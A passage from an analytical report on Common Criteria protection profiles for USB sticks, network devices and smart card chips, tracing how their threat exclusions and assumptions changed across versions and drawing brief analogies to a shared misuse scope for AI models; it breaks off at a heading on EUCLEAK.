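Exclusions begin in the essential requirements, the first written stage of this procedure, before any vendor has a formal role. The requirements must state what access the attacker has, which rules out attackers with more access. They may also name threats that the profile should ignore.

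Common Criteria's *USB Portable Storage Device Essential Security Requirements* (2013) describes a USB stick that encrypts everything the user stores on it and asks for a passphrase before decrypting anything. The stick does the encryption itself, without relying on the host computer, and never keeps the passphrase in permanent storage, so a thief who takes it apart finds only encrypted data. The requirements assume that the thief has unlimited time and any equipment on the market, including electron microscopes, to make clear that the protection must come from cryptography rather than a tough case.

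The group then excluded what it called the Evil Maid attack, an example still associated with the procedure. The attacker steals the stick, alters its hardware and returns it. The unsuspecting owner types the passphrase, which the altered hardware records. The attacker then steals the stick again and reads the passphrase, so encryption no longer protects the data.

The requirements also do not oblige the stick to check the user's files for malware. They exclude attackers who change the stick's internal software by physical means rather than through the USB connection. The group assumed that the host computer would not expose the passphrase.

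The group gave its reasons openly. It wanted objective, repeatable tests for evaluators, a profile finished in reasonable time, and requirements that did not go well beyond current best practice and that several developers could meet. These reasons are sensible, but none concerns how likely the excluded attack is or how much damage it would do. An attack can fall outside the scope because it is hard to test for or because most products would fail.

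Excluding attackers who get hold of the same stick twice is defensible. Someone who leaves a stick on a train needs protection from whoever finds it, and encryption gives that. Repeated access is a worry for diplomats and people with determined enemies, and they can read on the second page of the requirements that the profile will not cover it. The agency that wrote the Windows 2000 profile was just as frank about its limits, but the public first saw them in the finished document. For USB sticks, eleven governments endorsed and published the exclusion six years before the profile was final.

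The requirements also resemble the short security document that Drimer and colleagues proposed, in their length and in stating what the designers assume about attackers.

### Who decides what

Once the community exists, it owns the profile's content. Its members turn the essential requirements into threats and assumptions, and then into requirements from the standard's catalogue. They look for the minimum set of requirements that can gain consensus, and they describe the USB profile in its text as a minimal baseline for later profiles to build on.

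Setting minimum requirements by consensus favours the most reluctant member. If one vendor cannot meet a requirement at a reasonable price, the easiest way to reach agreement is to drop the requirement or make it optional. A member who wants a stricter one has to persuade everyone who objects. Government experts in the community can argue for stricter requirements, but only as members, with no veto over the text.

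Governments kept approval over the supporting documents, which tell evaluators what to do for each requirement. This division makes sense because countries that accept each other's results need to know that laboratories ran the same tests. In practice the approval is light. For profiles up to EAL2, the first scheme to use a supporting document considers whether it follows the standard, and if the scheme reports no problem, everyone may treat the document as approved. Twice a year, the countries' maintenance board also examines some of these documents for consistency with each other and with the standard. That check does not cover whether the threat list is adequate.

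Vendors could negotiate other requirements for USB sticks, but not the strength of passphrases and algorithms. The working group left that to the national cryptographic authorities of the countries that committed to the requirements.

When the profile is finished, each government may publish an endorsement statement to explain how it will use the profile, for instance by requiring it in purchases. The community then maintains the document. The full drive encryption community published drafts of version 3.0 for comment in November 2025, and the network device community has revised its list of threats several times. In November 2025, however, the USB profile was still at version 1.0, written for an edition of the standard that the countries replaced in 2022.

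### How the exclusions changed during drafting

The finished document, Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for USB Portable Storage Devices*, names five threats. An attacker may try to read the user's data, change the stick's software, get hold of its keys, guess the passphrase or install a false update. To protect the data, the stick uses the passphrase to produce one key, which unlocks a second key, which decrypts the data. After a set number of wrong guesses, the stick destroys the second key and the data can't be recovered.

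The assumptions are more interesting, because the community did not simply copy what the governments had written.

| Subject | Essential requirements, 2013 | Finished profile, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A stick that someone altered and returned | Openly out of scope | The owner discards a recovered stick if there is reason to suspect tampering |
| The host computer | Does not disclose the passphrase | Trusted, free of malware that could interfere with the stick, and used only by authorised people |
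| The link between stick and computer | No assumption | Protected against eavesdropping and tampering |
| The user | No assumption | Receives instruction in secure use |
| The attacker | Unlimited time, any equipment on the market | "Basic" attack potential |
| Malware in the user's own files | Openly out of scope | Out of scope, in a footnote |

The profile no longer names the Evil Maid attack. Instead, it assumes that owners will take responsibility for throwing away a stick if they suspect tampering. This does not address the attack, which succeeds only when the owner suspects nothing, and the profile does not require a stick to show signs that someone has opened it. The 2013 document makes clear that the product offers no protection here, but readers of the profile have to work this out by comparing the assumption with a list of requirements, and many buyers will read the assumption as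 ordinary advice about lost property.

The profile demands exact conformance, so a vendor that builds a stick able to resist this kind of tampering cannot add the feature to a security target that claims the profile. The vendor can write its own target and get it recognised up to EAL2, but then it loses the benefit of the shared profile.

The change in what the profile assumes about the host computer matters more for ordinary users, who often plug their sticks into computers they do not control. In 2013 the governments wanted a stick that malware on a computer could not corrupt, so that it would not carry the infection to the next machine. The finished profile assumes that the computer is free of any malware that could interfere with the stick. It still counts changes to the stick's software as a threat and requires the stick to resist them, and an attacker can always attempt such changes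 from his own computer. But a vendor whose product misbehaves on an infected computer can now point to an assumption that covers the case.

The profile also now assumes a weaker attacker. The attack potential in a profile guides how hard the laboratory tries to break the product, and an attacker with basic potential is not expected to have equipment such as an electron microscope. The writers would probably answer that the equipment makes no difference, since even a perfect reading of the chips yields encrypted data and breaking the cipher is outside the profile's scope. That holds as long as the vendor has implemented the encryption properly. Skilled attackers look for implementation flaws, and the laboratory will now put less effort into finding them.

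People outside the community can't easily tell who wanted these changes. The revision history attributes the edits of late 2015 to public comments and most of the later ones to cryptography, but it doesn't mention any assumptions. Vendors may have asked for the changes, or evaluators may have wanted conditions they could test under. The changes do show that the community can narrow the scope further while it controls the text, even after a public exclusion at the start.

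### The safeguards

The procedure commits communities to six principles that a World Trade Organization committee set out in 2000 for international standards. The documents should be public (transparency), and any interested party should be able to join (openness). No supplier or country should be favoured, and participants should resolve their disagreements (impartiality and consensus). The standard should meet a real need (effectiveness and relevance) and not duplicate or contradict others (coherence). Developing countries should have a fair chance to take part (the development dimension).

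These trade rules are mainly meant to stop a country or company from using a standard to shut out competitors, and they suit that purpose well. They do much less to prevent a weak threat scope, because excluding an attack treats no vendor unfairly if the exclusion suits them all equally. A critic can cite only the rule on effectiveness and relevance, and must still show that buyers need protection from the excluded attack. Competitors who agree on which attacks their products need not withstand must also consider competition law, which is a greater concern for a handful of AI developers than for the many makers of USB sticks.

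A government that thinks the essential requirements are too weak can say so in a position statement, which stays on the website beside the statements in favour. These published objections can help outside critics. Jonathan Shapiro criticised the Windows 2000 profile as a lone academic, but under the collaborative procedure a national security agency might have made the same argument. The objections are less useful when the profile changes later, because governments take their positions on the essential requirements. For USB devices, the list of assumptions grew after most governments had taken theirs.

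The last safeguard is that governments can withhold endorsement. Countries that recognise a certificate do not promise to buy the product, and a government can decline to endorse a profile and ask for something stricter in its own purchases. This threat works only if vendors expect the government to be a large customer and the government cares enough to carry it out. Common Criteria's *USB Portable Storage Devices* (2021), a status page dated 3 May 2021, lists position statements from eight governments but no endorsements, almost six months after the profile was published. The official list later showed an endorsement link beside the profile, but it shows one for every entry. The early lack of endorsements may have reflected disapproval, but loss of interest seems likelier. By May 2021, two of the eight, Denmark and Finland, were no longer among the nine national schemes that the page named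 as involved.

### Seven years for a USB stick

Seven years passed between the governments' requirements and the published profile. In August 2013, almost a year after the vision statement, atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website, none of them collaborative, though it acknowledged that a good profile takes time.

The USB working group was delayed partly because it went first and had to invent the procedure while following it. It found that every community would need the same cryptographic requirements, and proposed four shared documents on them. The USB community then waited for a separate cryptography group, and the profile's revision history has no entry between September 2016 and October 2018. In the draft for the last public comment period, which ended on 21 December 2018, Common Criteria's *USB Portable Storage Devices* warned that some of the evaluators'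 instructions, such as those for random number generation, were still incomplete. The cryptography group published its shared specification in February 2025, more than four years after the USB profile.

Other communities moved faster. The firewall and full drive encryption communities published the first versions of their profiles in February 2015, less than two and a half years after the vision statement. By the dates in Common Criteria's *News and Events* and the official list, the database profile took a little under four years from the public review of its essential requirements, and the application software profile took about five years from its first draft list of threats. These figures are rough because the starting points differ, but they suggest that two to five years is normal and that an effort can take longer if it depends on another committee.

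Demand for the USB profile may have fallen by the time it was ready. The United Kingdom, one of the governments with a position statement, stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in October 2019, two months before the profile's final version. It cited limited demand from its market and developers, and said that evaluating individual products was becoming less important to overall security. It also said it would continue to help with collaborative profiles.

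There is also little sign that anyone used the USB profile. In November 2025 the official list showed it as uncertified, which puts it outside mutual recognition until a scheme examines it. Some schemes do this when the first product comes in for evaluation. The supporting document was also still awaiting review, which a first use would have prompted. Both gaps suggest, but do not prove, that no vendor had completed an evaluation against the profile. Of the eight technical communities, those for application software and dedicated security components also had no profile that had completed the review.

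A slow procedure does more harm where products change quickly. Since June 2019 the countries have archived certificates after five years, which is less time than the USB profile took to write. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a misuse scope negotiated at this pace would describe attackers as they were several model generations earlier.

The countries circulated a first draft of the procedure in January 2013 and released the final version, revised to simplify the process, on 30 October 2023. By then, all eight communities had already published their first profiles, working from drafts of the procedure.

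## Network devices: how one shared threat list changed over four versions

The USB profile was still at version 1.0 almost six years after its writers finished it, but the community that writes the network device profile has kept revising its text. It published a first draft for public review on 5 September 2014 and reached version 4.0 on 25 November 2025, so anyone can compare the versions to see how a shared list of threats and exclusions changes after the first agreement.

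The *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025), from the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), defines a network device as one that connects to a network and has an infrastructure role there. Its examples include routers, switches, firewalls, virtual private network (VPN) gateways and intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for signs of attack. Phones and office computers don't count.

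The profile sets the same minimum requirements for all these devices, whatever their purpose. A device must protect remote administration, make administrators log in, keep a log of security events, check where software updates come from, and offer some protection against common network attacks. A device that meets the profile is meant to "behave well" on the network and do no harm.

Version 1.0 of the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (NDFW iTC, 2015) appeared on 27 February 2015, less than six months after the public draft. Version 2.0 followed in May 2017 and version 3.0 in April 2023, with four smaller revisions between 2018 and 2023. The document grew from 112 pages to more than 200, mostly because of cryptography and new kinds of product. The list of threats barely changed, going from nine in version 1.0 to eight in version 4.0.

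### The eight threats

| Threat in version 4.0 | What the attacker does | What the device must do |
|---|---|---|
| T.UNAUTHORISED_ADMINISTRATOR_ACCESS | Poses as an administrator, poses as the device, replays a recorded session or intercepts a live one | Demand a login, encrypt remote sessions, lock or end sessions, react to repeated wrong passwords |
| T.WEAK_CRYPTOGRAPHY | Breaks outdated algorithms, short keys or predictable random numbers | Use the algorithms, keys and random number generation that the profile allows |
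| T.UNTRUSTED_COMMUNICATION_CHANNELS | Exploits badly designed or non-standard protocols to read or alter sensitive traffic | Use standard protocols such as TLS, SSH or IPsec |
| T.WEAK_AUTHENTICATION_ENDPOINTS | Exploits a sound protocol that relies on weak proof of identity, such as a guessable shared password | Properly authenticate whoever is at the other end |
| T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE | Supplies a doctored software update | Check the update's origin and content cryptographically |
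| T.UNDETECTED_ACTIVITY | Changes security settings without the administrator noticing | Log events with reliable times and be able to send the log to another machine |
| T.SECURITY_FUNCTIONALITY_COMPROMISE | Steals or replaces keys and passwords, or takes advantage of weak passwords | Keep keys unreadable, destroy them securely, store passwords safely |
| T.SECURITY_FUNCTIONALITY_FAILURE | Abuses a failed or compromised security function without logging in | Test itself for failures |

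Since version 2.0, the profile has listed under each threat the requirements that address it. It omits the layer of product objectives that the Windows 2000 profile had between policies and requirements, which makes weak coverage easier to find. The last threat in the table has only one requirement, the self-test. A self-test can catch a corrupted file or a broken encryption module, but it is much less likely to catch a programming mistake in a function that runs exactly as written.

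The wording of this threat also changed more than the protection against it. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, the threat began with a component that might fail and leave the device open, rather than with an attacker. ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (version 2.2e, 2020) adds an external, unauthorised attacker who makes use of the failure. The new wording fits the standard better, since a threat is supposed to have an agent, but the protection is still the self-test.

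The attackers in this list are hostile outsiders who may control the systems between a device and its administrators. This is a large improvement on CAPP, the Windows 2000 profile, which assumed that every system the computer communicated with was under the same management. The network device profile is written for uses such as connecting a company's router to the internet. Both profiles exclude attackers with physical access to the machine and administrators who turn against their employer.

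The community also limited the list to threats that all network devices share. Threats specific to one type of device, such as sneaking forbidden traffic past a firewall, belong in other documents.

### The twelve assumptions

At the head of the assumptions the writers state that the profile has no requirements against the threats these cover. Seven of the twelve apply to every device:

- Somebody protects the device physically, so it need not resist tampering.
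- The device's core function is networking, and administrators do not use it as a general-purpose computer.
- The device gives no assurance about traffic that merely passes through it.
- Administrators are trained, follow the instructions, choose strong passwords and mean no harm.
- Administrators regularly install the updates that vendors release for known flaws.
- The computers that hold administrators' private keys protect those keys.
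- Administrators make sure nobody can recover keys or passwords from equipment they discard.

Another assumption applies to distributed devices, in which several components work as one product, such as a set of sensors and the central unit that manages them. The assumption is that the administrator checks that every component and its logging are running. The remaining four assumptions apply to virtual devices, which exist only as software on a shared computer.

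The exclusion of passing traffic is the one most likely to surprise a buyer, since a router's purpose is to forward other people's traffic. The profile excludes it because it covers only what all network devices have in common, and a switch and a firewall handle forwarded data quite differently. A certificate under this profile alone therefore concerns only the security of the device itself: its administrative sessions, stored keys, logs and updates. The laboratory does not examine whether an attacker can read customers' unencrypted data as it crosses the router.

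The assumption of physical protection is reasonable for a router in a locked data centre, but less so in a small branch office, where the router may sit on a shelf behind the counter. Under the matching objective for the device's surroundings, physical protection should suit the value of the device and the data it holds, so each buyer has to judge whether a site is secure enough.

Version 1.0 had six assumptions, version 2.0 had eight, and versions 2.2e to 4.0 have twelve. Most of the increase came from new kinds of product rather than from a steady widening of the exclusions. In eleven years, the only new assumption that applies to an ordinary physical device is the one about discarded equipment, and no assumption has been removed.

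### Three changes, version by version

| | 1.0 (2015) | 2.0 (2017) | 2.2e (2020) | 3.0 (2023) | 4.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak administrator passwords | Separate threat | Separate threat | Separate threat | One sentence in the threat about stolen credentials | As in 3.0 |
| General-purpose computing | The device does not offer it | The device does not offer it | The device does not offer it | The device does not offer it | Administrators do not use it, even if the device allows it |
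| Virtual devices | Excluded | Only if the hypervisor and hardware are part of the evaluated product | With or without the hypervisor in the product | As in 2.2e, with a contradiction removed | As in 3.0, with more detail about the hypervisor |

The threat T.PASSWORD_CRACKING described an attacker who uses a weak administrator password to gain unfettered access to the network's traffic, and who may then exploit other devices' trust in the compromised one. Version 1.0 named the threat and had requirements for managing and storing passwords, but none for reacting to repeated wrong guesses. Version 2.0, NDFW iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2017), added such a requirement. It listed four defences against the threat: rules on length and characters, hiding the password as someone types it, a limit on consecutive failed attempts, and safe storage.

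Version 3.0 of ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2023) no longer lists the threat separately. The threat's first sentence now appears at the end of the threat about stolen credentials, without the explanation of what the attacker gains. All four defences remain, but version 3.0 made them conditional on choices a vendor makes elsewhere in its security target. Version 4.0 applies the password rules to devices that use passwords, and the limit on failed logins to devices that allow remote administration with passwords. This seems sensible, because a device that accepts only cryptographic keys has no passwords to guess.

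The more important limit on password protection has been in every version. The profile requires the device to accept long passwords but assumes that administrators choose good ones. If an administrator picks a weak password that the rules allow, and an attacker guesses it within the permitted number of tries, the device has still met its requirements.

**General-purpose computing.** Versions 1.0 to 3.0 assume that the device does not provide services "that could be deemed as general purpose computing", such as a platform for ordinary applications. Version 4.0 instead assumes that administrators treat the device as a network device, install no outside software on it and turn on nothing unrelated to networking, even if it has an interface that would let them.

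There is a good argument for the change. Under the standard, assumptions should describe the product's surroundings, but the old sentence described the product itself. A vendor could also have read it as a promise that would go untested.

The new wording also makes the profile easier to meet. A vendor whose router lets administrators run their own programs would have had trouble with the old wording, but can now rely on the assumption that administrators will behave well. That assumption doesn't hold for an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account and can use the same interface. Version 4.0 is also not entirely consistent, because one of its objectives for the operational environment still states that the device has no general-purpose capabilities, such as compilers or user applications, beyond those needed to run it. Laboratories could therefore differ over whether to apply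 that objective or the more lenient assumption.

The USB community made a similar change when it replaced an explicitly excluded attack with an assumption about how careful owners behave. The equivalent for AI models would be to replace "the model does not help with this" with "companies that deploy the model do not let their customers ask for this". The second version may divide responsibility more realistically, but it also relieves the developer of a duty without removing any threat from the list.

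A virtual network device is a router or firewall that runs as software inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine runs on a hypervisor, a program that lets one computer run several virtual machines at once. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can control everything running on it.

Version 1.0 excluded virtual devices. Version 2.0 admitted them but counted the hypervisor and the hardware as part of the product, so the hypervisor had to meet the relevant requirements too. The vendor had to test each hypervisor and hardware platform it named, unless it could argue that they were equivalent. Each computer could run only one virtual network device, and no other virtual machines doing unrelated work.

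Those terms remove much of the reason for having a virtual device, which is to share a computer with other software. By version 2.2e the community had added an easier route, Case 1, which evaluates only the virtual device. The hypervisor and hardware are treated as part of its environment, and four assumptions replace testing them: the hypervisor's administrators are trustworthy, they keep it up to date, they have configured it correctly, and it isolates virtual machines from one another. The harder terms remained available as Case 2.

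Responsibility for attacks through the hypervisor, or from a neighbouring virtual machine, therefore moved from the vendor under version 2.0 to the buyer under Case 1. The community probably had little choice if it wanted to certify virtual devices as people use them, because a vendor of virtual routers often does not make the hypervisor and cannot answer for it. But a buyer who sees two certificates for virtual devices under version 4.0 has to find out which case each one used, because the difference covers an entire layer of software.

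Version 2.2e also contradicted its own Case 1, because a sentence in its assumption about general-purpose computing still treated the hypervisor as part of every virtual device and ruled out other virtual machines. Version 3.0 corrected this three years later by limiting that sentence to Case 2. Version 4.0 is stricter about Case 1. The vendor must name the compatible hypervisor versions and the minimum hardware, and the assumption about isolation now lists what the hypervisor must keep separate, including virtual networks. Nobody tests these things under the profile, but a buyer can at least check them against a list.

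The revision history gives almost no reasons for these changes. Its entry for version 3.0 mentions "comments received", and only the entry for version 2.2e names a subject, an updated description of virtual devices. ND iTC publishes its technical decisions on a separate page. A reader with only the profile can see that a sentence changed, but not which member asked for the change.

From version 1.0 through version 4.0, the profile has not covered software-only devices, meaning network functions that run as an ordinary program on somebody else's operating system. Version 1.0 said that later versions were expected to cover them, and version 4.0 says nearly the same thing. Version 1.0 made a similar promise about distributed devices, which the community kept in version 2.0.

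### What exact conformance leaves to the vendor

The profile has required exact conformance since version 1.0, so a vendor cannot leave out the log, skip the check on updates or assume that the network is safe.

Exact conformance also forbids additions, which has odder results. The profile covers intrusion detection systems but puts intrusion detection itself out of scope, along with virus scanning. A certified intrusion detection system has therefore been shown to protect its own administration and updates, but the certification doesn't cover whether it detects intrusions.

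Add-on documents called modules are supposed to fill such gaps. Each module adds threats and requirements for one type of device, and the community lists the modules that vendors may combine with the profile. The community publishes one of these modules itself, for firewalls that track connections when deciding what to let through. Version 1.4e of that module dates from June 2020, and version 2.0 came out on 30 March 2026, four months after version 4.0 of the profile.

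The profile doesn't require firewall vendors to use the module. It lists firewalls as examples of network devices, so under the profile alone a vendor can have a firewall certified as a network device without having its filtering examined. A national scheme or a government buyer can insist on the module, but a private company that sees "certified firewall" in a brochure may not know to ask about it.

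Vendors also choose which protocols protect the device's connections, and each protocol has its own detailed requirements. They can claim optional requirements too, such as counting the log entries that the device had to discard. Since version 3.0, the options have included procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them. These procedures are voluntary, even though one of the profile's seven general assumptions is that administrators install the fixes vendors release.

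The choice of evaluated configuration probably matters more than any of these. The certificate covers the product in the form the laboratory examined, and the profile lets vendors leave out the central console that most large customers will use to manage many devices at once. If each device meets all the requirements without the console, the evaluation excludes it. The vendor may have the console certified separately under another profile, or not at all. A console shared with other kinds of product cannot be included either, because the community does not support devices that depend on one. But an intruder who takes over the console may be able to send commands to every device it manages, and the devices will treat those commands as coming from a trusted administrator.

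The same choice would arise under a shared misuse scope for AI models. A developer could submit a model without web search or the ability to run code, pass the evaluation, and then sell the model with both. The list of threats would be the same for every company, but each company would still choose which product to have evaluated against it.

The community lists versions 3.0e and 4.0 as current and version 2.2e as withdrawn. Two routers on sale at the same time can therefore be certified against different versions, and a buyer who wants to compare the routers has to compare those versions first.

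### Three attacks against version 4.0

The text is precise enough to show where responsibility for a particular attack would fall. The three cases below are hypothetical, so they don't show how often each kind of attack happens.

Suppose the web page where administrators log in contains a programming error, and a specially crafted request from the internet gives an attacker control of the device without a password. This attack is within the threat scope, because the profile is meant to stop outsiders from gaining administrator access, and the last threat in the table describes someone who uses security functions without logging in. But the defences listed under those two threats are logins, encrypted sessions, limits on wrong passwords and self-tests, and the attack bypasses all of them. None of the functional requirements is specifically meant to make programming errors rarer or harder to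 exploit.

This attack is in scope, but the error would have to be found in the laboratory, where the evaluation is not very deep. The assurance requirements include a basic description of the product's interfaces, tests of whether the device meets the requirements, and a vulnerability survey, the lightest form of vulnerability analysis in the standard. In a survey, the evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and try out what they find, assuming an attacker with basic skill and equipment. A test of the login page would confirm that it asks for a password, but the evaluation would probably miss an error that nobody has published.

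If the same error is in a feature that no module covers, such as a VPN login page on a device certified as a plain network device, the laboratory has even less reason to look there, though an attacker who exploits the error still gains control of the machine.

In the second case the vendor has already published a fix, and an attacker uses the flaw against a company that has not installed it. The assumption about regular updates excludes this attack. That is fair to the vendor if the company has waited a year, but less clearly fair if it has waited a week, because the profile says only that updates happen "on a regular basis". The assumption also does not cover the period before a fix exists. A vendor can take six months to produce one without breaking a mandatory requirement, since the procedures for correcting flaws are optional. A small change could narrow this exclusion more easily than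 any other in the profile, by making those procedures mandatory and setting deadlines for both vendors and customers.

The third attacker steals an administrator's private key from a laptop and logs in with it. The profile has excluded this theft since version 1.0 by assuming that the computer holding the key protects it. The device cannot distinguish this login from a genuine one. The profile still requires the device to log what the intruder does and to be able to send the log elsewhere, so that the company can at least reconstruct the attack. The intruder may also find an interface for running other software on the device. Until version 3.0, the profile assumed that no such interface existed. In version 4.0, only a sentence left over in the objectives rules it out, and a vendor could argue that the new assumption overrides that sentence.

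## Smart card chips: vendors that wrote a demanding profile

The network device profile lets a vendor assume that somebody keeps the router in a safe place. A company that makes chips for bank cards and passports can't assume this, because the card goes home with a customer who may lose it or may be the attacker. The chip holds secret keys that prove the card is genuine, so anyone who extracts them can copy the card. The chip makers' own profile requires resistance to attackers with high attack potential, the top level on the Common Criteria scale, while the USB and network device profiles require resistance only to basic attackers.

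### Seven threats and two assumptions

Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Inside Secure wrote Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* (2014). It built on a profile that Eurosmart, the industry's association in Brussels, issued in 2007. The laboratory Brightsight evaluated the 2014 profile, and BSI certified it that February. The current version is Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), for which Thales replaced Inside Secure as a sponsor.

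The companies did not use the governments' collaborative procedure, and outsiders had little say. Eurosmart's *Public Consultation on Draft PP-0084* (2025) gave the public twelve days in September 2025 to comment on the revision. Vendors with this much control could have written themselves an easy profile, as the cash machine manufacturers did in 1999. Instead, the chip makers listed seven threats that cover most of what a well-equipped attacker can do to a chip in his possession:

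- **Inherent leakage:** he measures the power the chip uses, the signals it gives off or the time it takes, and works out its secrets.
- **Forced leakage:** he disturbs or alters the chip first, so that it leaks more than it normally would.
- **Physical probing:** he reads data directly from the circuits.
- **Physical manipulation:** he changes the circuits or the stored data.
- **Malfunction:** he causes errors by running the chip outside its normal conditions, for example with a sudden change in voltage.
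- **Abuse of functionality:** he uses functions that should not be available after delivery, such as factory tests.
- **Deficient random numbers:** he predicts the numbers that the chip generates for purposes such as making keys.

The profile makes only two assumptions. One is that the companies that package and personalise the chip after the manufacturer delivers it protect it until it reaches the consumer. The other is that the software running on the chip handles keys and other sensitive data properly. The profile assumes nothing about the security of the manufacturer's own sites, because the evaluation covers it. It also assumes nothing about the packaging around the chip, although an attacker often has to remove it first.

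The assumption about software excludes a lot, since the profile states that a chip cannot protect data from malicious software running on it. The scheme partly makes up for this by linking the chip's evaluation to that of the finished card. The laboratory that evaluates the chip summarises its results in a report for whoever evaluates the card, and that report may call for extra tests of the chip and software together. The designers of British card terminals had no such document explaining what the terminal had to protect for the card to be secure.

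The minimum assurance level is EAL4 with three additions. One requires the laboratory to try to break the chip as an attacker with high potential would, and another requires stronger security at the sites where the manufacturer develops and produces the chip. The third, new in 2025, covers correcting flaws. The profile requires strict conformance, so vendors can add features and threats but cannot drop any.

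### Scoring an attack

European evaluators score each attack so that laboratories interpret "high" consistently. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published the scoring tables in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators award points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and number of chips an attack needs. They also award points if the attack used special test samples, such as chips with some protections switched off.

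They score each attack in two phases. Identification covers devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation covers repeating it on another chip, assuming a different attacker has a script from the first. They add the two scores, and a harder attack gets a higher total. To resist an attacker with high potential, a chip must have no workable attack that scores below 31.

Suppose a team buys a few bank cards, spends two months recording their electromagnetic signals and recovers a key. The team then writes instructions that a trained technician can follow in an afternoon. The attack is hypothetical, but the points come from ENISA's tables:

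| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than one month | 5 | Less than one day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special test samples | None | 0 | Not applicable | – |
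| Total | | 13 | | 9 |

The total is 22, so the chip fails. The manufacturer then adds countermeasures. Repeating the attack now takes more than a month, which scores 8 points instead of 3. Devising it now requires design documents that only certain teams inside the company can see, which adds 4 points. The total is now 31 and the chip passes, but four of those points depend on the company keeping its documents secret.

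The guidance also accounts for how people use the card. If a bank cancels a stolen card's keys within days, an attack that takes a week is not practical. If the card contains a key shared by the whole system, an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

The guidance allows about three person-months for testing a new chip from scratch. Evaluators do not have to carry out every attack in full and can estimate the rest from partial results. The manufacturer can challenge the score, and if it and the evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides.

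### The group that keeps the attacks current

The profile's seven core threats are general enough to last. The 2025 revision kept them while changing the optional features, the flaw-correction requirement and much of the wording. Knowledge of how to carry out the attacks changes, and a separate group maintains it.

According to Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS) began as an informal group of chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers who wanted evaluations to give comparable results. JIL stands for Joint Interpretation Library, the European schemes' shared set of guidance. Eurosmart now runs the group, and Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* lists an STMicroelectronics employee as its director. Vendors therefore help decide how much effort evaluators must put into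 attacking their products.

Government certification bodies are also members, and they make the final decision on individual scores. The Joint Interpretation Working Group's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) lists the French, German, Dutch, Spanish and British authorities as contributors and acknowledges the vendors and laboratories separately.

The scoring tables and general descriptions of the types of attack are public, but only people who work on evaluations have access to the detailed catalogue of attack methods. One reason for this secrecy, according to the 2014 profile, is that listing specific attack scenarios would instruct attackers. Another is commercial secrecy. Schröder explains in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* that the group based its examples on theoretical designs partly to protect the hardware developers. The scoring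 system is a third reason, because a chip can lose points if documents about its design become public.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the catalogue is complete. Even so, keeping the attacks separate from the threats works well, because the group can add a new technique without renegotiating the profile. Evaluators also rate old attacks as requiring less effort, because they count the points for devising a new method only up to a date set by the certification body and agreed across the European scheme. After that date, they treat the method as known. A shared misuse scope for AI could use the same division, with a stable list of harms and a restricted, regularly updated list of ways to get round a model's safeguards.

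### Why European countries kept the higher levels

When the worldwide arrangement limited recognition in 2014, European countries already had a separate agreement for products such as these, called SOG-IS (Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security). It allows high-level recognition only in technical fields where the participants have agreed on detailed methods, the main one being smart cards.

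The wider arrangement had too many members with too little in common to trust each other's laboratories at high levels. In the smart card field, a few countries used the same scoring tables, and their laboratories met to discuss the same attacks. According to a page for CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks*, smart card evaluations inspired some of the major changes then under way in Common Criteria. The worldwide reform took the idea of expert communities from the smart card field, but most of those communities settled for much lighter testing.

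Outside Europe, other countries need to recognise the same chip certificate only up to EAL2, because the profile is not a collaborative one.

The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and replaces EU countries' national schemes for the products it covers. It keeps the high levels and turns the smart card guidance into law. The group's tables used to bind laboratories through their national schemes, but now a document becomes binding only once the European Commission adds it to the EUCC regulation. This gives the guidance more force but makes it slower to change. National authorities endorsed the second version in March 2025, which only clarified some rules on access to information and referred to a new document. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) dates the final text 16 December 2025.

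### ROCA: weak keys from a certified chip

In October 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in how some Infineon chips generated RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out which two. Infineon's software built the primes from a pattern to find them faster. This left far fewer possibilities than there should have been, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the card. For keys of 2048 bits, a common length, this took a lot of computing, but a well-funded attacker could do it. Estonia had to replace the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

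The shared profile did not clearly cover this flaw. Its threat about random numbers concerns the generator, but Infineon's flaw was in the software that turned good random numbers into predictable primes. The 2014 profile had optional packages for two kinds of encryption and for hash functions (which produce short digital fingerprints of data), but none for RSA. A vendor that wanted RSA key generation certified had to add it through its own security target, as strict conformance allows.

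Infineon had its RSA library certified. *Comparing certificates*, from the sec-certs project, which collects certification records, lists a 2015 German certificate for an Infineon chip with optional RSA software. The software's version number, 1.02.013, matches the one in the public record of the flaw. The evaluation used the 2007 profile and the highest level of vulnerability analysis. Infineon later said that BSI had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification.

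The evaluators probably missed the flaw because their methods concentrate on what a chip leaks or how it behaves under attack, and this chip worked as its designers intended. Common Criteria also leaves the inherent strength of cryptographic algorithms outside its scope, so nobody in the evaluation clearly had the job of asking whether the shortcut was safe. The laboratory had access to the source code, but the standard does not require evaluators to read all of it. The researchers found the pattern by studying large numbers of keys, which a laboratory testing one chip would have had no particular reason to collect.

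The 2025 profile replaces the three packages with one general package that can cover any cryptographic algorithm. This package is still optional, so a chip can meet the shared profile without it.

### EUCLEAK: a threat the profile named

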